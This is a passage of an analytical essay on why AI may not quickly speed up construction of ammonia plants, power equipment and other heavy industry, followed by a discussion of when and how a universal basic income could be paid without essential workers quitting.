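Much of the wait for a transformer or turbine is time spent in a queue of orders. The average wait for a large transformer rose from about 50 weeks in 2021 to 120 in 2024, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, although transformers had not become harder to make. Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026* reports that by mid-2025 the wait was 128 weeks for power transformers and 144 for the kind that connects a power station to the grid. In May, pv magazine (2026) reported waits of up to four years for high-capacity units.

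In the summer of 2026, the wait for a new gas turbine was three years or more at Siemens Energy (Penrod, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*, 2026) and five years at Mitsubishi Power (S&P Global, *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026), while GE Vernova was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, 2026). Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* gives a wait of six years. It puts world orders at 110 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and factory capacity at 60 to 70 gigawatts. If the 110 gigawatts are one year's orders, the queue grows by about eight months of production every year. Manufacturers are expanding, but only a handful of suppliers can cast the blades for the hottest part of the turbine.

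### Where four years go

The Blue Point ammonia plant shows how the stages of a project overlap.

| Stage | Timing |
|---|---|
| Preliminary design | Usually 9 to 12 months, before the decision to build |
| Decision to build | April 2025 |
| Equipment | Most imported materials due about three years after the decision |
| Permits | Final construction permits in July 2026 |
| Construction | From August 2026 |
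| Commissioning and first ammonia | 2029 |

CF Industries had already been considering the plant for years when the table starts. According to Louisiana Economic Development's *CF Industries Announces Planned $2 Billion Carbon-Capture Ammonia Complex in Ascension Parish*, the company expected to decide in 2023. By the time it did, the cost had risen from $2 billion to about $4 billion.

Commissioning is the stage outsiders are most likely to forget. Engineers fill the pipes with water or gas under pressure to find leaks, run each compressor alone, load the catalysts and heat them slowly. They then join the sections together and try to make ammonia. They can't start a test until the one before is finished, and if a test fails, they may have to send a part back to its maker.

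Suppose a simpler project takes 48 months, including 12 for design. If AI cuts the design to one month, the project still takes 37. Even instant design would leave 36. The general rule, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is

*new time ÷ old time = (1 − f) + f/s*

where *f* is the share of the time that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets. Here *f* is a quarter and *s* is 12, which gives 0.77. Designing the plant twelve times faster finishes it only 1.3 times faster.

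When stages overlap, speeding up one of them may not shorten the project. Suppose the equipment takes 24 months to arrive after the 12 months of design. Meanwhile, the company spends 12 months getting permits and 6 laying foundations, so the foundations are ready 6 months before the equipment. Getting permits faster would not let assembly start sooner. Assembly then takes 8 months and commissioning 4.

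| Change | Project takes |
|---|---|
| None | 48 months |
| Design takes 1 month instead of 12 | 37 months |
| Permits take 1 month instead of 12 | 48 months |
| Equipment takes 12 months instead of 24 | 42 months |
| All three | 25 months |
| All three, and robots lay foundations and assemble twice as fast | 21 months |

Faster permits alone save no time, because the project would still have to wait for the equipment. Halving the equipment's delivery time saves 6 months rather than 12, because the permits and foundations then hold up the project. Planners call the longest chain of stages the critical path. At Blue Point, this path probably runs through the imported equipment, since the permits were granted long before most of that equipment was due.

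### The fastest cases on record

Governments have sometimes added capacity much faster than this. When Japan captured the plantations of Southeast Asia in early 1942, the United States lost about 90% of its natural rubber supply, and its stocks would have lasted roughly a year. American factories increased their output of synthetic rubber from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 750,000 tons in 1944.

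During the Second World War, the US government paid for about 51 synthetic rubber plants, at a cost of about $700 million, or around $13 billion in today's money, and bought what they made. Rival companies agreed to share patents and use one recipe, based on a rubber that German chemists had developed before the war. They had no time to find a better one, and truck tires made from it overheated unless manufacturers mixed in some natural rubber. Much of the raw material was made from grain alcohol, which cost more than making it from petroleum but was quicker to set up. The rubber plants also competed with aviation fuel plants and warships for valves and other parts. To save tires, the government rationed gasoline and set a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour.

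Germany opened its first floating gas terminal, at Wilhelmshaven, in December 2022, less than ten months after Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced that the country would build import terminals. Workers drove the first pile in May. The most complex machinery was already aboard the *Höegh Esperanza*, a ship built in 2018 that stores liquefied gas and warms it back into gas, so crews only had to extend an existing pier and lay a pipeline to the grid. A law passed that spring let such projects skip the usual environmental impact assessment and shortened public consultation. Environmental groups objected to the chlorine the ship would release into the sea. By November 2022 the government expected its floating terminals to cost more than €6 billion, over twice its first estimate. The Wilhelmshaven terminal produced no gas itself but could import about a twentieth of what Germany used.

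Most of the Covid vaccine factories were also conversions. BioNTech agreed in September 2020 to buy a working plant in Marburg, Germany, with about 300 experienced staff, and European regulators approved it for vaccine production in March 2021. The US government ordered hundreds of millions of doses before it knew which vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete file. Emergent BioSolutions had less success in Baltimore, where its staff contaminated a batch of one vaccine with material from another. Congressional investigators later found that nearly 400 million doses had gone to waste. A drug for thyroid eye disease ran short for several months because the factory that filled its vials had to give priority to vaccines.

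These projects were all urgent, and they shared three other conditions. A government promised to buy the product or pay for the plant, so companies did not have to worry about demand five years later. Officials relaxed rules or gave the project priority. The builders used a design, ship or factory that already existed. This last condition matters most for building this quickly again, because giving one project priority does not shorten the wait for the others.

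Ammonia plants have also been built quickly. During the First World War, the German company BASF built a new works at Leuna in about eleven months, starting in May 1916. It had a working design from its first plant, a government loan and an army that needed explosives, and some of its builders were prisoners of war. Modern plants are bigger and much more efficient, but they depend on a few very large machines that not many firms make. A country desperate for fertilizer could perhaps still build several small plants in two years or so, at a higher cost per tonne, if it could get the compressors.

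### Robots that build robots

Robots could shorten the stages that depend on people, and they might also make the equipment that is in short supply. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note from the nonprofit Forethought, argue that this could start a feedback loop in which robots build factories that make more robots. As in claim B, they expect machines to take over physical work later than office work. They describe three stages.

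In the first, people still do the physical work, but AI directs them. Workers would wear cameras and microphones so that AI could advise each of them in real time, and AI would also reorganize whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better individual work would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, for a combined gain that they round to tenfold. This gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work. The threefold figure seems generous, since the best firms probably owe part of their lead to better equipment and products, which AI advice can't provide.

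In the second stage, robots do all the physical work, including making robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long the robots would take to double their number in two ways:

- **From factories.** In 2022 US manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add about $2.6 trillion of value. At that rate, factories would need about two years to produce their own worth in new factories. Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI could speed this up two to four times, which gives a year or less.

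- **From robots.** A humanoid robot that costs $100,000, works day and night and is twice as productive as an average worker would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so it would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to between one and two years because new factories are expensive to build in a hurry. Then they shorten it to about a year because AI would replace the office staff who make up part of a robot's cost.

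Both methods assume today's machinery, along with AI that can control it as well as people control their own bodies. Elsewhere the note gives "a few years" for the first doubling, so one year is a loose estimate.

The doublings would then get faster, because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. If a robot takes half as much effort to make, robots multiply twice as fast. Based on cost records from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the effort to halve after every one to five doublings. If it halves after every three, the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and the next three take three months each. After 18 doublings, or just under six years, the robots double in less than a week, and 100,000 of them have become 26 billion, about three for every person. If the effort halves after every five doublings,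 it takes just under ten years to reach that speed.

In the third stage, microscopic machines would do the building. Davidson and Hadshar limit the final speed to a doubling every few days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. They call their note rough and say that some types of equipment might not get cheaper as quickly, which could slow the whole process.

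Binder (2026) estimates a similar speed in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using US government records of what 402 industries buy from one another. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work people do.) He finds that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year, without other new technology, by reinvesting most of what it makes in more machines. Doing this today would be pointless because nobody would be free to run the extra machines.

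The first doubling in Binder's model is much slower, because today's economy makes few robots and few of the machine tools needed to build them. Electricity output takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Investors would outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, so he expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first. A more technical version, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, requires that people's consumption never fall below today's level. That is reasonable for measuring how fast such an economy could grow, but it means the model can't be used to predict whether fertilizer or medicine would run short along the way.

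### What might hold them back

The most concrete objection is the wait for equipment. The online essay *Counting Atoms* argues that even with $30 billion, relieving the transformer shortage would take three to four years, because transformers need workers who haven't yet been trained and a special steel whose mills take about five years to build. One company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, at a rate of 48 a year. The essay estimates that doubling this output would take five to seven years, partly because the machines' mirrors take so long to polish.

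Binder argues that manufacturers can make up for long construction times by starting more projects at once. If they start ten ammonia plants every year, ten will eventually open every year, however long each one takes. But if the economy doubles every year, it will be four times as large by the time a two-year plant opens, so the delay slows growth a lot. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* explains that the average delay is about half the construction time because builders spend the money gradually, so a plant that takes four years to build has a delay of about two. *Part 2* assumes an average delay of about four to six months, which lengthens the first doubling of electricity in its fastest case from 2.4 years to about four.

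The estimate of a short delay assumes that robots would build day and night. The model's best precedent is Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which took 168 days to build. A car factory is mostly a large shed full of machines that suppliers already make in quantity, while an ammonia plant needs custom vessels with thick steel walls. The precedent is therefore more encouraging for robot factories than for fertilizer plants.

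The equipment needed for mining may limit growth less than people expect. *Part 1* estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne as miners moved to poorer deposits, but that this would barely slow growth. Its model accounts less carefully for the decade or more it takes to open a mine. Oil is an exception, because *Part 1* finds that building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the remaining oil.

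Some steps take time no matter who does them. Engineers usually judge concrete by its strength after 28 days, although builders can use mixes that gain strength faster. Storage tests on a drug take months. More robots can run more tests at once, but each test still takes just as long. Permits take time partly because a survey of nesting birds has to wait for spring, and partly because officials and courts can be slow. AI could have written Holcim's 40 studies in a few days, but the plant's opponents would still have had the right to object.

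In response to worries about permits, Binder argues that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere and that some government would allow it. That may be true of robot factories, but it applies less to a refinery or water main that a country needs on its own soil.

The other limit is the number of robots. Davidson and Hadshar counted fewer than 100,000 humanoids ever made by 2025, and the world's stock of all robots last doubled over six years. The fastest case in *Part 2* has 20 million robots at work about four years after full automation begins. Reaching that number from 100,000 would take nearly eight doublings, or about one every six months.

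Running the existing plants would take far fewer robots. American ammonia plants, cement plants, refineries, power companies and drug makers employ about 830,000 people. If one robot could do the work of two people, they would need about 415,000 robots. Companies sold perhaps 15,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. If sales doubled every year, the total sold from 2026 would pass 415,000 near the end of 2029. That would be enough only if every robot went to these plants and could do the work. The best models still fail most of the hardest physical tasks. Trucks would have to be automated separately.

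### Has AI sped up any construction yet?

There is little sign that AI has shortened construction times in heavy industry. When CF Industries first proposed its Louisiana plant, before today's AI tools existed, it estimated that a large ammonia plant took about four years to build and start up after the decision to go ahead. The current schedule, from April 2025 to 2029, is just as long. New gas-fired power stations took five years in 2025, up from three and a half in 2023, according to BloombergNEF figures reported by Oil & Gas 360 (2026). Orders from data centers are one reason for the longer wait, which would hide any time AI saved in design.

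AI has sped up parts of some projects. In 2025 Microsoft and the Idaho National Laboratory began using it to draft the documents that nuclear plants need for their licenses. The power company AES uses a robot to lift solar panels into place and says the robot halves installation time. Solar farms suit robots unusually well because the same job repeats thousands of times on open ground.

The fastest large projects of the AI boom have been data centers, but their owners used the same methods as the wartime builders. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI fitted out a data center in Memphis in 122 days. It had plenty of money, used an empty factory and ran portable gas turbines before it had air permits for them.

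Software could help soonest by finding capacity that already exists. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker quoted by Power Magazine, says he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings, less than half the average wait. He blames the longer waits on utilities buying only from familiar manufacturers. He sells transformers, so he has a reason to say this, and utilities have good reasons to check new suppliers carefully. But if he is even partly right, an AI system that helped utilities vet more suppliers could save a year without a new factory.

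Blue Point's owners still plan to have people build it. According to World Fertilizer's *CF Industries, JERA and Mitsui break ground on Blue Point One*, the project will create an estimated 3,900 construction jobs over four years, and a little over 100 permanent jobs once the plant is running.

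## Must automation come before cash transfers?

A large ammonia plant takes three to five years to build, and robots that can run and repair existing plants may take longer to arrive. Office workers could lose their jobs well before then. If claim B is right, the government can't pay these workers enough to live on until machines drive the fuel trucks and fix the compressors. Other people want payments to grow as machines take over more of the work, and some want payments to start now, whatever machines can do.

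### Too much cash or too little

Tomas Pueyo's essay in Uncharted Territories gives the strongest version of the worry behind claim B. He argues that if 90% of jobs were automated, a large UBI could leave jobs such as nursing unfilled, but people without jobs couldn't live on a small one.

He reckons that with a UBI of $1,000 a month and very cheap goods, an electrician who earns $10,000 would be rich, and that $5,000 or even $3,000 could be enough to draw people into the trades. A nurse who earns $3,000 on top of that UBI has four times as much to spend as someone who doesn't work. If the UBI is $10,000, the same wage gives her only 30% more than someone who doesn't work, which may not be enough to persuade her to work night shifts.

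Pueyo expects energy, land and raw materials to be the last things that machines make plentiful, because "it's harder to move atoms than to move bits". Fertilizer, cement and fuel are mostly energy and raw materials, so there could be a long period in which software has replaced most office workers but nobody can quickly produce more ammonia. A large UBI during that period would let people bid up food and fuel prices even if no operator resigned.

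But part of his argument weakens claim B. He expects so many jobless people to try to enter the trades that wages there fall. Anyone who predicts mass unemployment has to explain why the unemployed would turn down the jobs that are left. The best explanation is that they need time to train, which supports starting the payments gradually rather than waiting for full automation. Pueyo expects governments to raise benefits as automation spreads, until everybody can live comfortably.

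He worries more about who would pay. About 45% of people in Western countries work, so each worker supports roughly 1.2 people who don't. If only 10% worked, each would support nine. He puts the free cash flow of seven of the largest American technology companies at $450 billion for 2025, a figure he got from the chatbot Grok. Shared among all Americans, that comes to $110 a month each.

One economic model comes closer to recommending a wait. In *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, the best policy for American workers is to lower both capital taxes and transfers while automation is under way, and to introduce a partial basic income in the long run, with capital taxed more heavily than labor. The argument concerns investment in machines, not staff shortages at fertilizer plants. Workers also gain little from waiting, the equivalent of 0.7% of their consumption,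 compared with 21.6% for business owners.

### Phasing out work a little at a time

Korinek and Juelfs (2022), in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, ask who should stop working first as machines produce more. They imagine a planner who decides who works and how to divide the economy's output, with the goal of maximizing total well-being. The planner first releases from work people with low productivity and low job satisfaction, because the economy loses little output without them and they gain as much free time as anyone else would.

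A small example shows how gradual this can be. Suppose three people can produce 10, 40 and 100 units a year, and each would give up 18% of their consumption to avoid working. The planner divides all output equally. Well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so an extra unit adds less to the well-being of someone who already consumes more.

| Machines produce more than | Who stops working |
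|---|---|
| 5 units | The person who makes 10 |
| 480 units | The person who makes 40 |
| 1,450 units | The person who makes 100 |

The most productive person keeps working until machines make almost ten times as much as all three people could, but consumes no more than the two who have stopped. Korinek and Juelfs point out that this ideal arrangement leaves the most productive people worse off than the least productive, because they have less free time.

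In a real economy workers could quit, so Korinek and Juelfs treat the planner's choice as a benchmark rather than a policy. Each person has a reservation wage, the lowest pay they would accept for a job, and it rises with income from other sources. Korinek and Juelfs expect generous transfers to reduce the supply of labor, which would raise wages and let workers demand better conditions. They see this as a benefit, but someone who accepts claim B would see it as the start of the problem.

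The model also can't show whether diesel would run out, because it adds everyone's work into a single total, in which an accountant's extra hours can make up for a missing tanker driver. Long-haul drivers earn modest wages and many dislike the life, so a government that chose whom to release from work by pay and job satisfaction alone might let them go early. To avoid a shortage of drivers, it would also have to consider how hard each worker was to replace.

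### A small payment that can grow

Korinek (2023) proposed a "seed UBI" in *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future*, a written statement to the US Senate. The government would pay everyone a token amount now, mainly to set up the payment system, and the amount would rise automatically if AI began to replace workers on a large scale. He wanted one policy that would work whether AI resembled earlier technologies, matched people at all work within 20 years, or matched them at all office work within five. He gave each possibility at least a 10% chance.

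Korinek opposes a large UBI for now because, he says, the existing safety net directs money to those who need it at a lower cost, not because of shortages. He favors starting small because the payment system takes a long time to build. The US pandemic response supports this. The government paid most people within weeks in 2020, but many who didn't file tax returns waited months.

The proposal does not specify what would make the payment rise. If it rose with the number of office jobs lost, it could become large while people still drove every fuel truck, which is the risk described in claim B. A more careful rule would also take into account vacancies and pay in a few essential jobs. For example, the government could raise the monthly payment by $100 every six months and pause if vacancies for tanker drivers or plant operators passed an agreed level. That would slow the increases only if workers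 were leaving.

### When could AI profits pay for a UBI?

The computer scientist Aran Nayebi asks how productive AI would have to be before the government could fund a UBI from its share of the income that AI earns. Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, gives the answer as a formula:

*γ = [b ÷ (Θ × (1 − c) × α^(1/σ) × (A × κ)^((σ−1)/σ))]^σ*

γ is how productive AI must be, relative to automation before AI, on the tasks machines can do. The other letters are inputs, which he mostly takes from US statistics.

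| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| b | Cost of the UBI as a share of GDP | 0.11 |
| Θ | Share of AI income the government collects | 0.145 |
| c | Share of AI income that goes on running costs | 0.6 |
| α | Share of tasks that machines can do | 0.42 |
| σ | How easily one task can replace another | 0.66 |
| κ | Value of all capital divided by yearly GDP | About 3.3 |
| A | General productivity, with 2017 as 1 | 1.07 |

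The UBI is $1,000 a month for each American adult, which costs about $3.1 trillion a year. The terms with α, A and κ multiply to about 0.14, the share of GDP that automated capital earns when γ is 1. After costs, the government collects 5.8% of that income (0.145 × 0.4), or about 0.8% of GDP. It needs 11% of GDP to fund the UBI, which is 13.5 times as much. Raising 13.5 to the power of 0.66 gives 5.6, so AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation. If the government collected a third of AI income, AI would have to be 3.2 times as productive. If AI's productivity doubled every year from 2025, it would pass the 5.6 threshold around 2028, and if it doubled every ten years, around 2052.

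But the formula gives 5.6 only because it holds the ratio of capital to GDP fixed while γ rises. If the government keeps 5.8 cents of each dollar that AI capital earns, that capital would have to earn 1.9 times GDP to raise 11% of GDP, and capital can't earn more than the whole economy produces. So with the costs and taxes in the table, AI profits could never fund this UBI, however productive AI became. To fund it, the government would have to collect at least 27.5% of AI income, and even if it collected a third, AI capital would have to earn 83% of GDP.

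We can therefore learn little from the dates, but the case is stronger for Nayebi's conclusion that what the government collects matters at least as much as what AI can do. He lists several ways to collect more, including royalties, better enforcement of corporate taxes, and public ownership along the lines of Norway's oil fund.

### Would a funding rule tell us whether there is enough diesel?

If half of America's ammonia plants lost their operators, farmers would be in serious trouble. But the missing ammonia would be worth about $4 billion a year, or around 0.01% of GDP, so none of the inputs in Nayebi's formula would change noticeably and the threshold would still be 5.6.

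The reason is that the model divides workers evenly among all the tasks that people still do, and the size of the UBI doesn't affect how many of them work. No task can lose its workers, so the model leaves out the event that claim B is about. In his plain summary, *An AI Capability Threshold for Funding a UBI*, Nayebi calls the threshold "explicitly a funding result, and not a welfare result", and it also doesn't show whether the supply of goods would hold up.

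The test can mislead in the other direction too. A government that can't fund a UBI from AI profits might still fund one from ordinary taxes, as it does pensions, and every plant might keep its staff. Amartya Sen showed that a country can have enough food while some people can't buy it. Here, by contrast, a government can have enough money while one essential good is missing.

A model that tests claim B has to track essential workers separately. *Universal Basic Income with Time-Decaying Currency* (2026) does this in a computer simulation where the government pays the UBI in money that loses value over time. When sellers accept that money for only a limited part of what people buy, nearly all essential workers stay in their jobs at every payment level tested. Once acceptance passes a critical point, essential work drops suddenly, again almost regardless of payment size. The simulation follows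 invented people who obey simple rules, so it is weak evidence about real drivers. But it does show how essential work could collapse abruptly, which matters to anyone who plans to raise payments until problems appear.

### Paying people now

Some supporters of a universal basic income expect AI to create enormous wealth. Elon Musk wants a government-funded "universal high income" in case of mass unemployment (Mureithi, 2026, *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*). Others would support a basic income even without AI. The Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank in London, calls a world without scarcity "somewhat fantastical" and doubts that automation will reduce the number of jobs much. It still wants a basic income, preferably as a negative income tax, because it thinks cash would be simpler than existing benefits and would leave people freer to run their own lives.

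This argument avoids much of claim B. If a basic income replaces benefits that people already receive, the total cash they get rises by less than the full payment. Low-paid workers who now lose benefits as they earn more might even have more reason to work. But a plant operator who gets no benefits now would still receive new money, so the argument is strongest for modest payments.

Mureithi (2026) argues in *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income*, written for the Basic Income Earth Network, that people's security shouldn't depend entirely on finding a job. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues more narrowly that uncertainty about the pace of job losses doesn't excuse failing to help workers today.

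Another argument for paying people now is that cash transfers would speed up automation. Santens, in *AI Will Rapidly Transform the Labor Market, Exacerbating Inequality, Insecurity, and Poverty*, observes that people who lose their jobs and have no other income take whatever work they can find. This pushes down wages, which makes machines a poor investment. Suppose a parcel-sorting machine costs $35,000 a year. A company won't buy it while desperate people will do the job for $30,000, but it will if a basic income lets them hold out for $40,000.

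The effect depends on a working machine being for sale. It could speed up automation in warehouses and at checkouts now, but no robot can replace a fitter at an ammonia plant at any price. The effect also depends on the cash raising wages. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, a UBI leaves companies' decisions to automate unchanged, because it goes equally to people with and without jobs, so it doesn't affect how much spending disappears with each job.

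Income security can also make workers less likely to fight automation. In 1960, longshoremen on the US West Coast agreed to let employers bring in machines and drop old work rules. In return, the employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed pay. Containers then spread through the ports without the long fight that many had expected. Unlike a UBI, the deal covered one group of workers and tied the money to jobs that were about to change. By 2026, California's truck drivers had no such deal, and their union was suing to overturn the rules for self-driving trucks.

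### What the disagreement turns on

The size of the payment explains much of the dispute. A UBI of $1,000 a month for every American adult would cost about 11% of GDP. Pueyo's $10,000 a month would cost about $31 trillion a year, almost everything the country produces. No economy could afford that before machines had multiplied its output, so the supporters of claim B are right about payments of this size, though because of limited total output rather than people quitting their jobs. For a payment of a few hundred dollars a month, hardly anyone expects large numbers of people to quit, and the trials found small effects on work even at $1,000.

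They also disagree about whether higher pay can keep the most important workers in their jobs. Growiec and colleagues note that if robots are scarce when AI can already do office work, manual workers may temporarily gain at the expense of office workers. Drivers and fitters would then get a raise without any government action. In the model in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), the best policy is to tax AI and subsidize manual work if manual workers are the group most tempted by the terms the tax system offers to others.

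The source of the money affects both workers and prices. A tax on wages takes money from the same drivers the government wants to keep, and *Universal basic income isn't always AGI-proof* argues that taxing wages can't insure people against losing them. Taxes on capital avoid that problem. Growiec and colleagues favor a UBI funded by such taxes that rises with capital income, so it would also grow with automation. Fortune (2026) reports that the British minister Jason Stockwood has suggested taxing technology companies. One supporter of a dividend, writing in *Forward Future's Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, wants such a tax to spread the gains from automation without slowing it.

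Borrowing puts off the choice. Ye and Benzell, in *A Pareto-improving UBI For Global Automation*, propose a transfer of up to 5.1% of US GDP, funded by debt for 20 years and by progressive income taxes after that. If the government creates new money instead, recipients can buy more but nobody else has to buy less. Where factories and workers are idle, output can rise. Where it can't, prices go up, or goods with fixed prices, such as urea in India, run short even if nobody has stopped working.

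Finally, they expect job losses at different speeds. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) describes one camp that sees AI as a normal technology and another that expects it to displace much of the working class within a decade. Mureithi's *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (2026) reports that Germany's Federal Employment Agency expects AI to eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years and perhaps create as many. Those losses are about 0.1% of German jobs a year. Mureithi also reports that American companies attributed 87,000 job cuts to AI between January and May 2026. American employers normally lay off well over a million people a month.

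At that pace, ordinary unemployment benefits could cope, and the government wouldn't need a large UBI soon. If machines instead took over physical and office work together, the government could pay people generously because trucks would no longer need drivers. Claim B matters most between these cases, when office work disappears quickly and physical work doesn't. That is plausible, because Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, thought robots able to do any human task were probably more than five years away. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, he expects wages to rise with automation up to some threshold and then collapse, which would leave a government little time to design a payment.

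### A UBI with higher pay for key workers

Suppose the United States pays every adult $1,000 a month while people still run all the essential supply chains. A tanker driver takes home $50,000 a year and his partner $30,000. He dislikes the job and is barely willing to keep it.

His household can spend $80,000 if he works and $30,000 if he doesn't, or 2.67 times as much. The UBI adds $24,000 in both cases, so the figures become $104,000 and $54,000, and working now gives them only 1.93 times as much. If that ratio is what keeps him in the job, he quits. To restore it, the household needs $144,000 when he works, so his take-home pay has to rise to $90,000. The general rule under this assumption is

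*new take-home pay = old take-home pay × (1 + household's UBI ÷ household's other income)*

The extra $40,000 costs his employer about $60,000 once taxes are added. Paying that to every truck driver and every worker in the essential plants is far more than necessary, because most of them are not close to quitting, so the resulting cost estimate is high. The table uses the worker numbers and output given earlier for each industry.

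| Workers | Cost per year | What it adds to prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 million truck drivers | $126 billion | $13 per tonne of freight |
| 400,000 in power stations and grids | $24 billion | Half a cent per kilowatt-hour |
| 350,000 in drug manufacturing | $21 billion | About 4% of spending on prescription drugs |
| 65,000 in refineries | $3.9 billion | 1.5 cents per gallon of fuel |
| 13,000 in cement | $0.8 billion | $9 per tonne of cement |
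| 1,600 in ammonia | $0.1 billion | $6 per tonne of ammonia |

The raises cost about $176 billion a year, or 0.6% of GDP. That is about $520 per person, while each adult receives $12,000 a year from the UBI. The UBI costs nearly 18 times as much as the raises.

A much smaller raise would probably be enough. Based on the OpenResearch trial's estimate, about 6% of such workers might leave if both adults in a household got the payment. If a 10% raise brings in 10% more drivers, which is a guess, employers could replace those who leave by raising pay about $4,000 for a driver who earns $65,000 before tax. Displaced office workers looking for jobs would make recruiting easier.

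The plan could fail in several ways. A new driver can qualify within a couple of months, but an ammonia operator needs a year or more, so the raises have to start well before the UBI does. Some people would use higher pay to retire early or work fewer weeks, so employers would do better to offer part of the raise as a bonus for each full quarter worked. If the government funded the UBI with a tax on wages, the tax would need to take about 22% of everyone's pay. Raising the driver's take-home pay by $40,000 would then cost his employer roughly $90,000.

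Fuel, cement and fertilizer companies could pass these costs on to their customers. Makers of cheap sterile injectables mostly couldn't, because their prices are fixed and their margins are thin. The government would have to fund the raise for their workers itself, or pay hospitals to buy the drugs at a higher price. Funding the raise for all 350,000 workers in drug manufacturing would take less than 1% of the cost of the UBI.
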